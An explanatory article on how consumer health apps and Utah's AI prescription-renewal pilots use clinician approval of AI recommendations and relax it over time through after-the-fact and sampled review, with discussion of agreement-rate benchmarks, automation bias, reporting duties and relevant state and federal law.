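# Human approval of AI recommendations in consumer health apps, and how it is relaxed over time

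## What an approval gate is and why health apps use one

Consumer health apps give people advice on food, exercise, sleep, symptoms, test results and medicines, often without an appointment. Many now use artificial intelligence (AI) to write that advice, chiefly large language models like those behind ChatGPT. Some of these services have an approval gate, a step in which a clinician, dietitian, coach or other staff member must approve each AI recommendation before it reaches the user or takes effect.

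An approval gate is expensive, and many services plan to loosen it. Staff still check the AI's recommendations, but only after users receive them, and later they check only some of them. Whether this is safe depends on how often the AI makes mistakes. A service learns the error rate largely from its reviewers' decisions, so safety also depends on how well they review.

### One recommendation, from draft to log

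An approval gate has to handle cases like one reported in Patient Care Online (2026). In a study of patient messages at a rural American health system, a 32-year-old woman who took medication for acid reflux reported persistent nausea. An AI draft suggested changes to her diet, but the physician instead asked whether she might be pregnant. Suppose the same message arrives in an app with an approval gate.

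The AI drafts a reply from the message and the service's other information about her, such as her age, her medication list, and perhaps food logs and laboratory results. Automatic filters then check the draft. Some are hard stops, fixed rules that the AI cannot override and that block a case or send it to a person. For example, a rule might ban any mention of a dose. Others are classifiers, programs that score a text for signs of danger. The weight-loss service Numan claims, in *Safety isn’t a feature*, that its classifier has caught messages that looked innocuous, and that staff could then step in before the risk reached the patient. A few lines about diet and nausea would probably pass these filters, and the draft then moves to the queue.

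The draft waits until a reviewer is free. The reviewer then opens it beside the user's message and data. This context matters because a reviewer who sees only the draft can judge its tone and general accuracy, but needs the patient's age and her own words to notice that the possibility of pregnancy should be addressed before any change of diet.

The reviewer can now do one of four things:

- approve the draft, which sends it unchanged;
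- edit it, here by adding the missing question;
- reject it, so that somebody writes a new reply;
- escalate, which means handing the case from the AI to a person who takes it over. A coach may have no business answering a question about nausea at all, and would pass it to a nurse or doctor.

Some services also tell the recipient how the message was written. UC San Diego's *Study Reveals AI Enhances Physician Patient Communication* describes a system in which each reply includes a notice that AI generated it and the physician then reviewed, edited and signed it.

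Finally, the service logs the draft, the text that went out, the reviewer's decision and how long it took. It can use the log to compute the agreement rate, which is the share of reviewed AI decisions that the reviewer accepts. If reviewers approve 70 out of 100 drafts unchanged, edit 20 and reject 10, the agreement rate is 70% if edits count as disagreement and 90% if they don't. An edit that trims a greeting also counts the same as one that adds the pregnancy question, unless reviewers record their reasons.

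### The stages of review

The gate is one of five arrangements a service may pass through, and each further down the table leaves more to the AI.

| Stage | What happens to the AI's output | Who can stop a wrong recommendation, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The service records it but does not use it | Nobody has to; people give all the advice |
| Approval gate | It waits for a person's decision | The reviewer, before release |
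| After-the-fact review | It goes out at once, and a person later checks every decision | Filters before release; afterwards the reviewer can only correct or recall |
| Sampled review | It goes out at once, and a person later checks a share, usually chosen at random | Filters before release; afterwards a reviewer, for the sampled cases only |
| Release with escalation only | It goes out at once, with no routine check | Filters before release; afterwards a user, pharmacist or other person who notices and speaks up |

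Silent running takes the most labour for the least return, because staff still do all their old work and none of the AI's answers reach users. It does let the service compare the AI with its own staff at no risk to users.

After-the-fact review differs from a gate only in its timing. The same person may check the same decisions just as carefully, but any error has already been sent. How much that matters depends on how soon the output takes effect. If a pharmacy will not fill a prescription until the next day, a reviewer has hours to cancel it. A chat reply to a worried user takes effect within a minute, and a reviewer who finds the mistake that evening can do little except send a follow-up message.

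When a reviewer checks only a sample of cases, the purpose of checking becomes to estimate how often the AI is wrong, so that the service can tighten review again if the error rate rises. Users whose cases fall outside the sample get no protection from the reviewer. In the last stage, the service no longer makes this estimate and relies on the AI, or on someone later in the process, to recognise cases that need a person.

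An advance rule states the condition under which a service may move to a stage with less human review. Utah's pilots of AI prescription renewal have put such rules in writing. A service can also be at different stages for different outputs. Numan describes a gate that pauses only the messages its classifier flags, so that a human can intervene. This protection depends on the classifier's accuracy, because no reviewer sees a message that the classifier wrongly passes.

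Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a scale of automation in the 1970s, and PetroWiki, the Society of Petroleum Engineers' online reference, lists a revised version with eight levels. At level 1, a human does the whole task except for the machine's actual operation. At level 5, the computer chooses an action and performs it if the human approves, which is an approval gate. At level 7, it acts and then informs the human, as in after-the-fact review, and at level 8 it does everything autonomously. At level 6, which has no counterpart in the table above, the computer acts unless the human disapproves. For example, a health app could hold each prescription for an hour and then send it to the pharmacy if no reviewer had objected. A reviewer who fell behind would then let errors through, whereas under an approval gate they would only cause delay.

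The scale grades single decisions, so it has no level for sampled review, in which a person checks one decision in twenty and never sees the rest. It also treats a task as a single unit. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and a designer can automate each of these to a different degree. In a health app, AI can do nearly all the analysis while a dietitian makes every choice. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human activity rather than simply replacing it. A coach who used to write advice and now checks it has a different job and can fail in different ways.

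### What people review, and who does it

Companies describe their own arrangements in terms that are often looser than "approval gate", and the descriptions below are their claims.

Vida, which offers coaching and care for metabolic conditions, says that its clinicians remain the final decision-makers and that every recommendation, message and intervention is "grounded in clinical expertise and reviewed accordingly". At its strongest, this could mean that everything needs approval, including coaching messages, but "accordingly" could also allow a lighter review when less is at stake.

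For diet plans, Berry Street's dietitians set a client's calorie and macronutrient requirements and can add allergies, preferences and household details. An AI tool then generates a week of meals, and the client receives the plan after the appointment. Berry Street refers to the dietitian's "input and oversight", but giving input is not the same as approving the plan, since a dietitian can enter a peanut allergy without checking the week's recipes for peanuts.

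Lotus AI, an American primary-care app, makes the broadest promise. Its App Store listing says that board-certified physicians review and validate every clinical recommendation, and its services include prescriptions, laboratory orders and care plans. According to HIT Consultant (2026), the AI searches a patient's records, test results and wearable data and flags possible problems for physicians to review. But the listing also says that Lotus AI provides general information, not diagnosis or treatment, unless a message is explicitly from a licensed physician. The app therefore has both gated and ungated output, and the company decides which remarks about a blood test count as clinical recommendations. The fitness company WHOOP makes a similar distinction within one product. It advertises laboratory testing that comes with a report and a personalised action plan, and it describes the report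 as "clinician reviewed".

Sometimes only a professional sees the AI's output. Nourish, a virtual nutrition service, gives its dietitians an AI summary of each patient's meal trends. Its product manager told Fierce Healthcare that the company was "not just blindly exposing this to patients" (*Exclusive look at Nourish's new suite of AI tools*). Estimates from Nourish's AI meal logging do go straight to patients, who can ask the AI to recalculate any that are wrong. At Sibly, a text-based coaching service for employees, AI suggests next steps and trained coaches write to the members. *AI-Enabled, Text-Based Health Coaching and Navigation for Employees to Support Health Outcomes* (2025), a study by the company, reports that the coaches receive 240 hours of training.

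The reviewer's training limits what these arrangements can catch. A Sibly coach has a bachelor's degree and learns listening skills, motivational interviewing and crisis response. This prepares the coach to judge a message about motivation, but poorly equips them to spot a drug interaction. Numan keeps AI out of the riskiest category. Its assistant, Nu, never gives dosing advice or suggests a change of medication.

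### Chatbots with no gate

Many health chatbots answer the user directly. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* (Xie, Liu and Liu, 2026) cites ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI began to roll out in January 2026, and the Gemini-powered coach in Google's Fitbit app. Such tools turn wearable data, what the user types and sometimes medical records into explanations and next steps, which the user sees before any professional has looked at them. Amazon says its Health AI explains lab results and gives guidance on symptoms 24 hours a day. Doctronic's *How Your AI Doctor Works* promises "quality care in seconds", with physicians available minutes later.

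Companies that employ coaches and dietitians also run chatbots of this kind. Omada describes an assistant that answers nutrition questions in real time between a member's contacts with their coach. Fierce Healthcare's *Nourish embeds generative AI assistant into patient app for 24/7 support* reports that Nourish gave patients an assistant that helps with meal planning and lab results and escalates to humans as needed. This assistant is an example of release with escalation only, while the same service also had summaries that went only to dietitians.

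Xie and colleagues place these functions on a continuum of risk, with general education, lifestyle coaching and sleep support at the low end and medication advice or the interpretation of a diagnosis higher up. They add that one session may cover several points on it. This makes it hard for a service to gate only the risky part, because a program has to detect when the subject changes, and a conversation about poor sleep can turn to sleeping pills within two messages.

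### What the gate is for

Most of the harms at issue come from plausible advice that does not fit the person. Xie and colleagues list incomplete answers to imprecise questions, correct information that patients misread because they lack clinical context, and advice that suits a different population. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026) reports research in which people often left out facts the chatbot needed for a diagnosis, and slight changes of wording frequently led to dramatically different advice. A filter that scans the reply for dangerous words will miss errors caused by a question nobody asked. A clinician at an approval gate can ask that question, as the physician did with the nauseous patient.

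Users also say they want the check. In an Australian survey, *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), 88% agreed they would be more comfortable if their doctor reviewed AI-generated summaries before sharing them. However, the question was about their own doctor, and an app's reviewer is usually someone the user doesn't know.

### What the gate costs

A service that issues 10,000 recommendations a day and allows two minutes to review each one would need about 333 hours of review a day. That is about 42 eight-hour shifts, even if reviewers never took a break or waited for work. With 40 reviewers, the service would clear 9,600 cases a day and add 400 to its backlog.

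Companies' staffing plans leave little time for this. OpenAI's *Healthify*, a customer story about an Indian health platform, says that AI lets each coach there manage up to 300 clients at once. If every client received one gated recommendation a day, the two-minute checks alone would take ten hours. Healthify's chatbot, Ria, was already answering most user messages directly by 2020. The company has since planned agents that would recommend food, sleep and exercise changes without waiting for a question, so the number of recommendations would no longer be limited by how often users ask. According to HIT Consultant, Lotus wants to make each doctor ten times as productive, which would reduce the doctor's time on a 15-minute consultation to 90 seconds.

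A bad draft may also need more than two minutes. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes the study that produced the nausea case, which analyzed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The study mainly measured how much a clinician would have to edit an AI draft before sending it. Patient Care Online lists the common faults as excessive length, missing follow-up questions, and irrelevant or inaccurate details. Clinicians may also choose not to start from the draft. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* covers more than 55,000 patient messages from October 2023 to August 2024, when models were much weaker than today's. Clinicians used the available drafts about 20% of the time, and response times improved by 7%.

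An approval gate makes users wait. Curai Health's *An online doctor visit AI plus real clinicians* promises that a clinician will review the case and send a care plan within 60 minutes, which is quick for medicine but slow compared with a chatbot that replies in seconds. An hour's delay hardly matters for a care plan, but it makes advice on what to order for lunch useless. People can respond faster than that. Sibly's coaches, who write the messages themselves, had a median response time of 132 seconds, but such speed requires enough staff on duty day and night.

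Relaxing the gate removes the wait before it reduces the labour. Reviewing every case after release ends the wait but saves no labour, because reviewers still spend 333 hours a day on the same 10,000 cases. The labour falls only when they review a sample. A 5% sample is 500 cases a day, which takes about 17 hours and can be handled by two or three people. If 1% of the recommendations are wrong, there are 100 errors a day. The sample will contain five of them on average, and the other 95 will reach users without ever being reviewed. Under the gate, reviewers would see all 100 before release, but they would still approve some because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

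## Written rules for reducing review: the Utah agreements

Companies whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah work under agreements that the state publishes. They set out the stages of human review and specify in advance the rules for moving from one stage to another. A diet or coaching app carries smaller risks, but its developers have to settle the same questions before they reduce human review.

Doctronic, which also runs a health chatbot without human review of its answers, signed the first of the prescription agreements in October 2025. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce called the arrangement the first state-approved programme in the country that legally allows an AI system to take part in prescription renewal decisions.

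### Temporary relief from state rules

Utah allows only licensed professionals to renew prescriptions, so a company whose software renewed them would risk enforcement for unlicensed practice. In 2024 the legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can offer a company a regulatory mitigation agreement, a promise not to enforce named state rules against that company for a limited time. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field must also sign the agreement, and in medicine that is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* lists two earlier agreements, one with ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and one with Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions.

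The office's signed contract with Doctronic is still titled *Draft Agreement*. For 12 months, it allows Doctronic's AI to authorise prescription renewals for Utah residents, and the division will not treat this as unlawful conduct. The division also agrees not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a clinician who is only the named prescriber on a renewal and has no direct contact with the patient. Other laws, including those on privacy and disclosure, still apply, and patients who are harmed can still sue.

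Utah's telehealth law requires a provider to document the patient's history and symptoms and to refer the patient elsewhere when necessary. Doctronic's AI counts as meeting these duties if it follows the interview and escalation steps in the company's own proposal, which is part of the contract. If Doctronic shortened the interview to save patients time, it could lose its regulatory relief.

### How a Doctronic renewal works

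Doctronic must first tell the patient that they are dealing with generative AI, how it will use their data, and how to complain to the state. The patient creates an account, and an outside service confirms their identity, which also stops one person from collecting refills through several accounts. The patient then photographs the prescription label or pill bottle. The AI checks that the name matches the patient's, reads the drug and dose, and queries Surescripts, a network that holds electronic prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a provider licensed in Utah.

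In the medical interview that comes next, the AI confirms how the patient takes the drug, what it is for and whether it works. It asks about side effects, allergies, symptoms, recent illness and follow-up laboratory tests, and checks the patient's other medicines and supplements for interactions. It then applies clinical guidelines to the answers and decides whether to renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

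If the AI approves a renewal, the prescription goes to the patient's pharmacy with a notice that it came from an AI system. During the approval gate, a physician must review the prescription before it goes out. The AI must escalate cases that are complex, contain conflicting information or suggest a complication. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and a pharmacist can send any renewal back to one. A patient whose identity or label the AI cannot verify gets only an email address for technical support.

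Much of the information in this process comes from the patient. If the patient forgets to mention a kidney problem, a physician who reviews the AI's decision using only the same interview can't know about it. The physician and the AI would both approve the renewal, and the log would record agreement. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether Doctronic should need access to the health record held by the patient's usual in-person provider. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, later lists improved requirements for health records and continuity of care among the changes to the pilot.

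### The three phases as signed

For the first 250 patients, licensed physicians review every AI renewal decision before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after the fact. From then on, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. The company analyses escalated cases every quarter and its overall performance and clinical outcomes every year.

While physicians are reviewing every case, they assess the medication history, the interaction screening and the AI's reasoning as well as the renewal itself. This matters because a renewal can be right by luck. If the AI never asks about other medicines and the patient happens to take none, the decision is fine, but the same omission may endanger the next patient. In an agreement rate based only on the final decision, this case would count as a success.

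The contract names the benchmarks for each phase but sets no numerical value for any of them. The benchmarks at the approval gate are the share of eligible requests that the AI approves, its agreement with physicians, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical failure. After-the-fact review adds the rates at which patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. Sampled review adds patient satisfaction and the time a renewal takes. Several of these are hard to interpret as safety measures. A high approval rate could mean that the patients are healthy or that the AI approves too readily, and pharmacists may escalate few cases because the renewals are good or because the pharmacists are busy.

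Read literally, the contract would let Doctronic leave the approval gate after its 250th patient, whatever the agreement rate. The state reads it more strictly. The medical board had asked for the pilot's suspension, and the Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), says that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" at the gate before it can advance. It also says that reviewers analyse each disagreement and score its risk with an established academic method. The state promises that after-the-fact review will happen soon after the AI issues the prescription. The contract itself sets no deadline for that review, so a physician might find a mistake only after the patient has taken the drug for weeks.

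### From 250 patients to 250 prescriptions per group

The state later changed the rule for when review can be reduced. According to the office's FAQ, each medication group now advances separately, after pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the change. The FAQ describes the old threshold as 250 prescriptions in total, but the signed contract counts patients, so someone who renews three drugs would count once under the contract and three times under the FAQ's description.

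Accounts of the pilot often mix the two rules. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (January 2026) already describes physicians reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which is close to the revised rule but differs from the signed one. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* also gives 250 per class, but then goes straight to random sampling of about 10%, omitting the 1,000 patients whose renewals physicians check after the fact.

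The change greatly increases the initial review work for physicians. Doctronic's original list of permitted drugs sorts them into at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular, metabolic and women's health. If the medication groups follow those classes, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before initial review ends for the whole list. The old rule could have ended it for every drug after 250 patients who mostly took statins and blood pressure tablets. The list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and the AI might have begun to renew these without initial review when physicians had hardly seen it handle either drug.

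Grouping only partly solves this problem, because drugs in one class can be very different. The class for mental and brain health contains melatonin for insomnia, several antidepressants, and memantine for dementia. It could advance after 250 antidepressant renewals, even if none of the patients had dementia. The cardiovascular class originally included both common cholesterol drugs and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. The state has since removed flecainide and the headache drug butalbital from the list.

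Utah could instead require Doctronic to reach 250 reviewed renewals for each drug. With about 190 drugs, that would mean more than 47,000 reviewed renewals, and the rarest drugs might never qualify for less review. Continued review may be right for a drug that the AI has hardly ever handled, but the requirement would remove much of the saving in labour. A compromise would be to group drugs by what can go wrong, so that those needing regular blood tests advance together.

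### Stricter rules for later companies

Legion Health renews psychiatric prescriptions, and Nolla Health's AI diagnoses acne and prescribes for it. Both have numeric pass marks.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | First 250 patients; later changed to 250 prescriptions per medication group | First 250 requests | Every prescription, with approval from two physicians |
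| To leave the gate | No numeric pass mark; state approval | Agreement above 98% | Agreement of at least 95% and no missed hard stops, over "hundreds of cases" |
| After-the-fact review | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Weekly |
| To reach sampled review | No numeric pass mark | Agreement above 99% | No separate figure in the state's FAQ |
| Sampled review | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |

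The figures for Legion come from a summary by the Utah Department of Commerce. A rate above 98% allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests, and a rate above 99% allows at most nine in 1,000. How much these results prove about rare errors is a separate statistical question. The 99% threshold protects future patients, whose cases a reviewer may never see, but not the 1,000 people in after-the-fact review, who receive their medicine based on the 98% result.

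Legion covers a much narrower set of drugs than Doctronic. Its AI renews maintenance medicines such as SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, but not benzodiazepines, antipsychotics or controlled substances. It must send a patient to a human clinician at any sign of suicidality, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* adds that incidents can trigger audits during the sampling stage.

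Nolla's AI judges how severe a patient's acne is and chooses a first treatment, rather than only renewing one a doctor has already chosen. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) quotes Zach Boyd, the office's director, calling acne "comparatively low risk". Under the rules in the FAQ, the AI may prescribe only creams and other topical treatments, and must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Two independent physicians licensed in Utah must approve each prescription before it is issued.

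The riskier task has the lower agreement mark, plausibly because two good dermatologists will often choose different creams for the same face, whereas a routine renewal usually has one right answer. The rule against missed hard stops covers cases where there is less room for opinion. The AI can disagree with the physicians about one patient in twenty and still advance, but it cannot advance if it prescribes for a pregnant patient when it should have stopped.

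Utah announced two more pilots alongside Nolla's in October 2026. August AI renews existing prescriptions for stable adults and may not start a drug or change a dose. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), August AI's system checks each request against Surescripts and screens for drug interactions and suicidality. Licensed prescribers review refills before release at first, and after release only in later phases. Like the other refill companies, August AI must meet the benchmarks in its own agreement before it can advance.

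Expect Fitness is the closest of the group to an ordinary consumer health app. It offers exercise plans to women with pelvic pain, incontinence or problems after childbirth. According to Holland & Knight, the AI turns a patient's questionnaire answers into diagnosis codes and uses them to draft a home exercise plan. Licensed physical therapists review the plans in the initial phase, but a therapist who saw only the plan would miss a wrong diagnosis.

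### Who sets the pass mark and who does the counting

A company may propose its own benchmarks, but the office and the licensing agency must approve them, with advice from clinicians, before anyone signs the contract. The office states that an AI tool ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate before it moves to lighter review, and that pilots advance "on evidence, not on schedule". Doctronic's signed contract does not fit this description, because the only numbers in it set out a schedule.

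Without a number in the contract, patients and outside experts can't tell whether the company met the standard, and the regulator can decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results. But a flat rate of 98% treats all disagreements alike, even though ten disagreements about whether a blood test is overdue may matter less than one renewal that ignores a dangerous interaction. A regulator with discretion can take this difference into account. Nolla's combination of a tolerant agreement rate and a strict rule on hard stops keeps much of the benefit of discretion, and outsiders can still check whether the standard was met.

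The physicians who review the AI may not be independent of the company that runs it. Doctronic's reports to the state include observations from its "in-house licensed physicians", and its pharmacist escalations go to its own doctors. If the same physicians review the AI, Doctronic is paying the people whose approvals allow it to reduce physician review. Dinsmore put the patient's charge for a renewal at $4, which would buy very little of a physician's time, so the company has a strong financial reason to make that reduction. The FAQ requires "independent" physicians for acne prescriptions but does not specify whether they must be independent of Nolla or only of each other.

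Using two reviewers doubles the labour but can show how often physicians disagree with each other. Under the Utah office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, a company's public reports should compare the disagreement rate between the AI and its reviewers with a measured disagreement rate between humans.

If two physicians working separately disagree on 6% of renewals, an AI that also disagrees with physicians on 6% does so no more than a colleague would, but it would fail Legion's test. If reviewers disagree with the AI on only 1%, the AI may be unusually good at choosing what most physicians would choose, but automation bias could produce the same figure. To tell these apart, at least some reviewers have to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. At an approval gate they normally see it first, which would tend to raise agreement. The published process doesn't specify how to measure human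 disagreement, so a company could compare the disagreement rate of reviewers who saw the AI's answer with that of physicians who decided without seeing one, which would make the AI look better than it is.

### What stays out, and what brings the gate back

All the prescribing pilots exclude controlled substances, and the office also excludes emergencies, acute care and patients whose condition is unstable. It says it is less willing to test an AI as the possible harm becomes greater and harder to undo. Excluding controlled substances only partly serves that principle, because it mainly addresses addiction and misuse. A blood thinner, for example, has little appeal as a drug of misuse but can cause fatal bleeding in the wrong patient. Legion's list of medical hard stops deals with this kind of danger more directly.

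The state also wants companies to treat escalation as a success. According to the FAQ, the agreements are written so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. This intention is clearer in Nolla's rules, where a missed hard stop prevents an advance, than in Doctronic's. Doctronic must report the share of requests its AI approves, but there is no target, so it is unclear whether the state wants that share to rise or fall.

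Once Doctronic has advanced, no event automatically restores the approval gate, but the office's director can bring back full review by changing the safety protocol in writing. If the company breaks its obligations, the office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement becomes void if the plan is inadequate. Either side can also end the agreement at any time for any reason.

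Under the rules for Nolla and Expect Fitness, a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event automatically pauses the AI's autonomous work and puts every case back under human review. The company must report the event to the state within 24 hours. Because the pause is automatic, the AI does not go on treating patients while people argue about whether the harm was bad enough. The company also needs clinicians it can call on, because if it dismissed most of its reviewers after advancing, it would have to replace them quickly or stop serving patients.

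These triggers respond to sudden trouble, so a gradual decline would not set them off, for example if a software update made the AI slightly worse at recognising severe acne. Reviewers might notice the decline in the monthly sample, where each disagreement gets immediate review, but the published triggers do not include a falling agreement rate. A company could close this gap by restoring the gate whenever agreement in the sample drops below the level required to remove it.

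### What companies must report

Doctronic sends the state a monthly report on how many requests its AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. It must give separate agreement rates for acceptances and denials. If the AI accepts 95 requests and denies five, and the physician agrees with every acceptance but none of the denials, the overall agreement rate is 95% even though all five denials were wrong and those patients may run out of medicine. The reports must also cover complaints and include excerpts from a random sample of cases. The company must also tell the state about any adverse health outcome it learns of.

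The state can adjust these duties during a pilot. According to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, the two sides agreed in the early months to put core safety measures first and leave economic and public health outcomes until later. This order is reasonable for a small pilot, but it delays evidence on whether patients benefit from lighter review.

The office's general process for healthcare pilots asks for more reporting than Doctronic's contract does. Companies meet the office each month to discuss the data and send a fuller report each quarter. The office expects a public version of the quarterly report that gives the pilot's current phase, the date of every advance and the results that justified it, and a broad description of the cases in which reviewers disagreed with the AI. By the end of the eleventh month, a company must also report on the pilot's overall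 safety and benefits, and can use this report to ask for an extension.

### Mello's criticisms and the state's answers

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and of law at Stanford, assessed the Doctronic pilot in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum. She said the pilot had meaningful safeguards and deserved "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand", because some patients struggle to see a doctor. According to Stanford Law School's 2026 summary of the commentary, published under the same title, she also found little evidence of how well the system worked before launch, and no plan for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's own findings.

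The contract supports her point about the early evidence. Doctronic's proposal relies on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company's chief executive co-wrote the study. Urgent care is also a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug they have taken for years.

Mello was also concerned that patients would lose a reason to see their doctor if an AI renewed their prescriptions. Physicians use an expiring prescription as a reason to see the patient and check on other problems. The contract limits the number of refills a patient can have before a visit, in person or by video, with a clinician licensed in Utah. This preserves some contact, though a clinician on a video call can't take the patient's blood pressure and may not know their history.

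On accountability, she pointed out that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm while the state was agreeing not to enforce its conduct rules. The state has since addressed much of this. Its slides for the medical board list changes to the terms to clarify liability, and according to the FAQ, companies may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their user terms. They must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure themselves, and every prescription goes out under a human physician's licence.

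Naming a physician as the prescriber provides less professional accountability than it seems to. Under Doctronic's contract, the division that licenses clinicians will not enforce its conduct rules against a clinician who relies on the AI and serves only as the named prescriber, even though the FAQ describes the licensing standards for responsible clinicians as "untouched". An injured patient could still sue that clinician for malpractice over a bad renewal. The division's promise matters most once human approval is no longer required, because the named prescriber may then never have looked at the case.

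The state has also moved towards the independent checks that Mello wanted. Its slides list third-party validation of Doctronic's reported data, and new proposals will go through outside clinical and technical review. The slides also name Mello as a member of the state's healthcare AI advisory group.

She also worried that a modest pilot would open the way to much broader uses. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* quotes her comparing it to the camel's nose in the tent and wanting someone to be "firmly holding the reins when the camel emerges". The state did broaden the uses within months. It announced the renewal pilot in January 2026 and had added first prescriptions for acne and care plans for pelvic floor therapy by October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).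 *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) noted that the new pilots could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review.

The state responds that each agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks, and that it demands more evidence as the risk rises. Doctronic therefore can't start prescribing new drugs just because it already renews prescriptions. The state could still sign a broader agreement with the next applicant, and in its slides it asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

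## What the law requires of human review

Utah suspends its rules for one company at a time. Elsewhere, health apps must follow the general law, and its rules on human approval vary widely from place to place. Illinois requires human approval of AI treatment plans in therapy. California lets a clinic omit the AI disclaimer from a message that a licensed person has reviewed. Federal device law does not require human approval, but removing it may cause a company's software to be classified as a medical device. Holland & Knight counts about 40 states with laws on how far providers can use AI in clinical care.

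### Illinois: approval every time

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on 1 August 2025. It forbids therapists to let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect a client's emotions or mental state, or interact directly with clients in therapeutic communication. AI may generate treatment recommendations or plans only with "review and approval by the licensed professional".

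The Act defines therapeutic communication broadly enough to include reassurance and emotional support. A therapist can approve a plan that AI has written, but can't let a chatbot conduct the conversation, even under close supervision. It is less clear whether a therapist may approve and send a comforting message that AI drafted. The AI would not be communicating with the client directly, but the Act permits AI only for administrative and supplementary tasks, and its definitions of both exclude therapeutic communication.

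The therapist must approve every plan, even if the AI has already produced a thousand faultless ones. The Act does not state that approval must come before the client sees the plan, but it would be hard to call a plan approved while the client was already following it. Reviewing only a sample of plans would clearly break the law, because the rest would never be approved. The state can fine a violator up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. If each unapproved plan counts as a violation, a service that sent out 1,000 of them could be fined up to $10 million.

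The Act exempts peer support and public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. A stress-management app could probably suggest breathing exercises without review, as long as it did not present them as treatment.

### California: a small reward for review

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about clinical information. Each message must disclose that AI generated it and explain how to reach a person. The resulting provision of the state code, the California Legislature's *Section § 1339.75*, waives both requirements if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. An amendment added this exemption, according to the Medical Board of California (2024). In August 2026, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences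 (2026) listed the disclosure duty as existing law.

Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024) interprets the exemption as requiring review before the message is sent. That makes sense because the disclaimer has to be in the message when the patient receives it. A clinic that switches to reviewing messages after they are sent must therefore add the disclaimer, but it does not have to show that its AI is accurate enough to skip prior review.

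Exempting reviewed messages from the disclaimer is too small an incentive to keep many approval steps in place, because adding a disclaimer costs far less than paying a clinician to review messages. The exemption can also leave patients worse informed. If a reviewer only skims a message, the patient gets neither a proper check nor any sign that AI wrote it. A clinic could avoid this by telling patients both that AI wrote the message and that a person reviewed it, as UC San Diego does.

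Approval by an unlicensed wellness coach would not qualify for the exemption, but the law may not apply at all to a company that sells a coaching app without running a clinic.

State rules like these could also face a federal challenge. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes a December 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to evaluate state AI laws and raises the possibility of lawsuits and funding pressure against them. The order does not remove states' authority over medical practice.

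### Federal law: who receives the advice

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency reissued on 29 January, explains the four conditions for this exclusion. The software must:

- not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as continuous glucose readings;
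- work from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines;
- support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment;
- let that professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

In non-binding guidance, the FDA states that software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. The company does not always need authorisation, because under other policies the agency chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk software.

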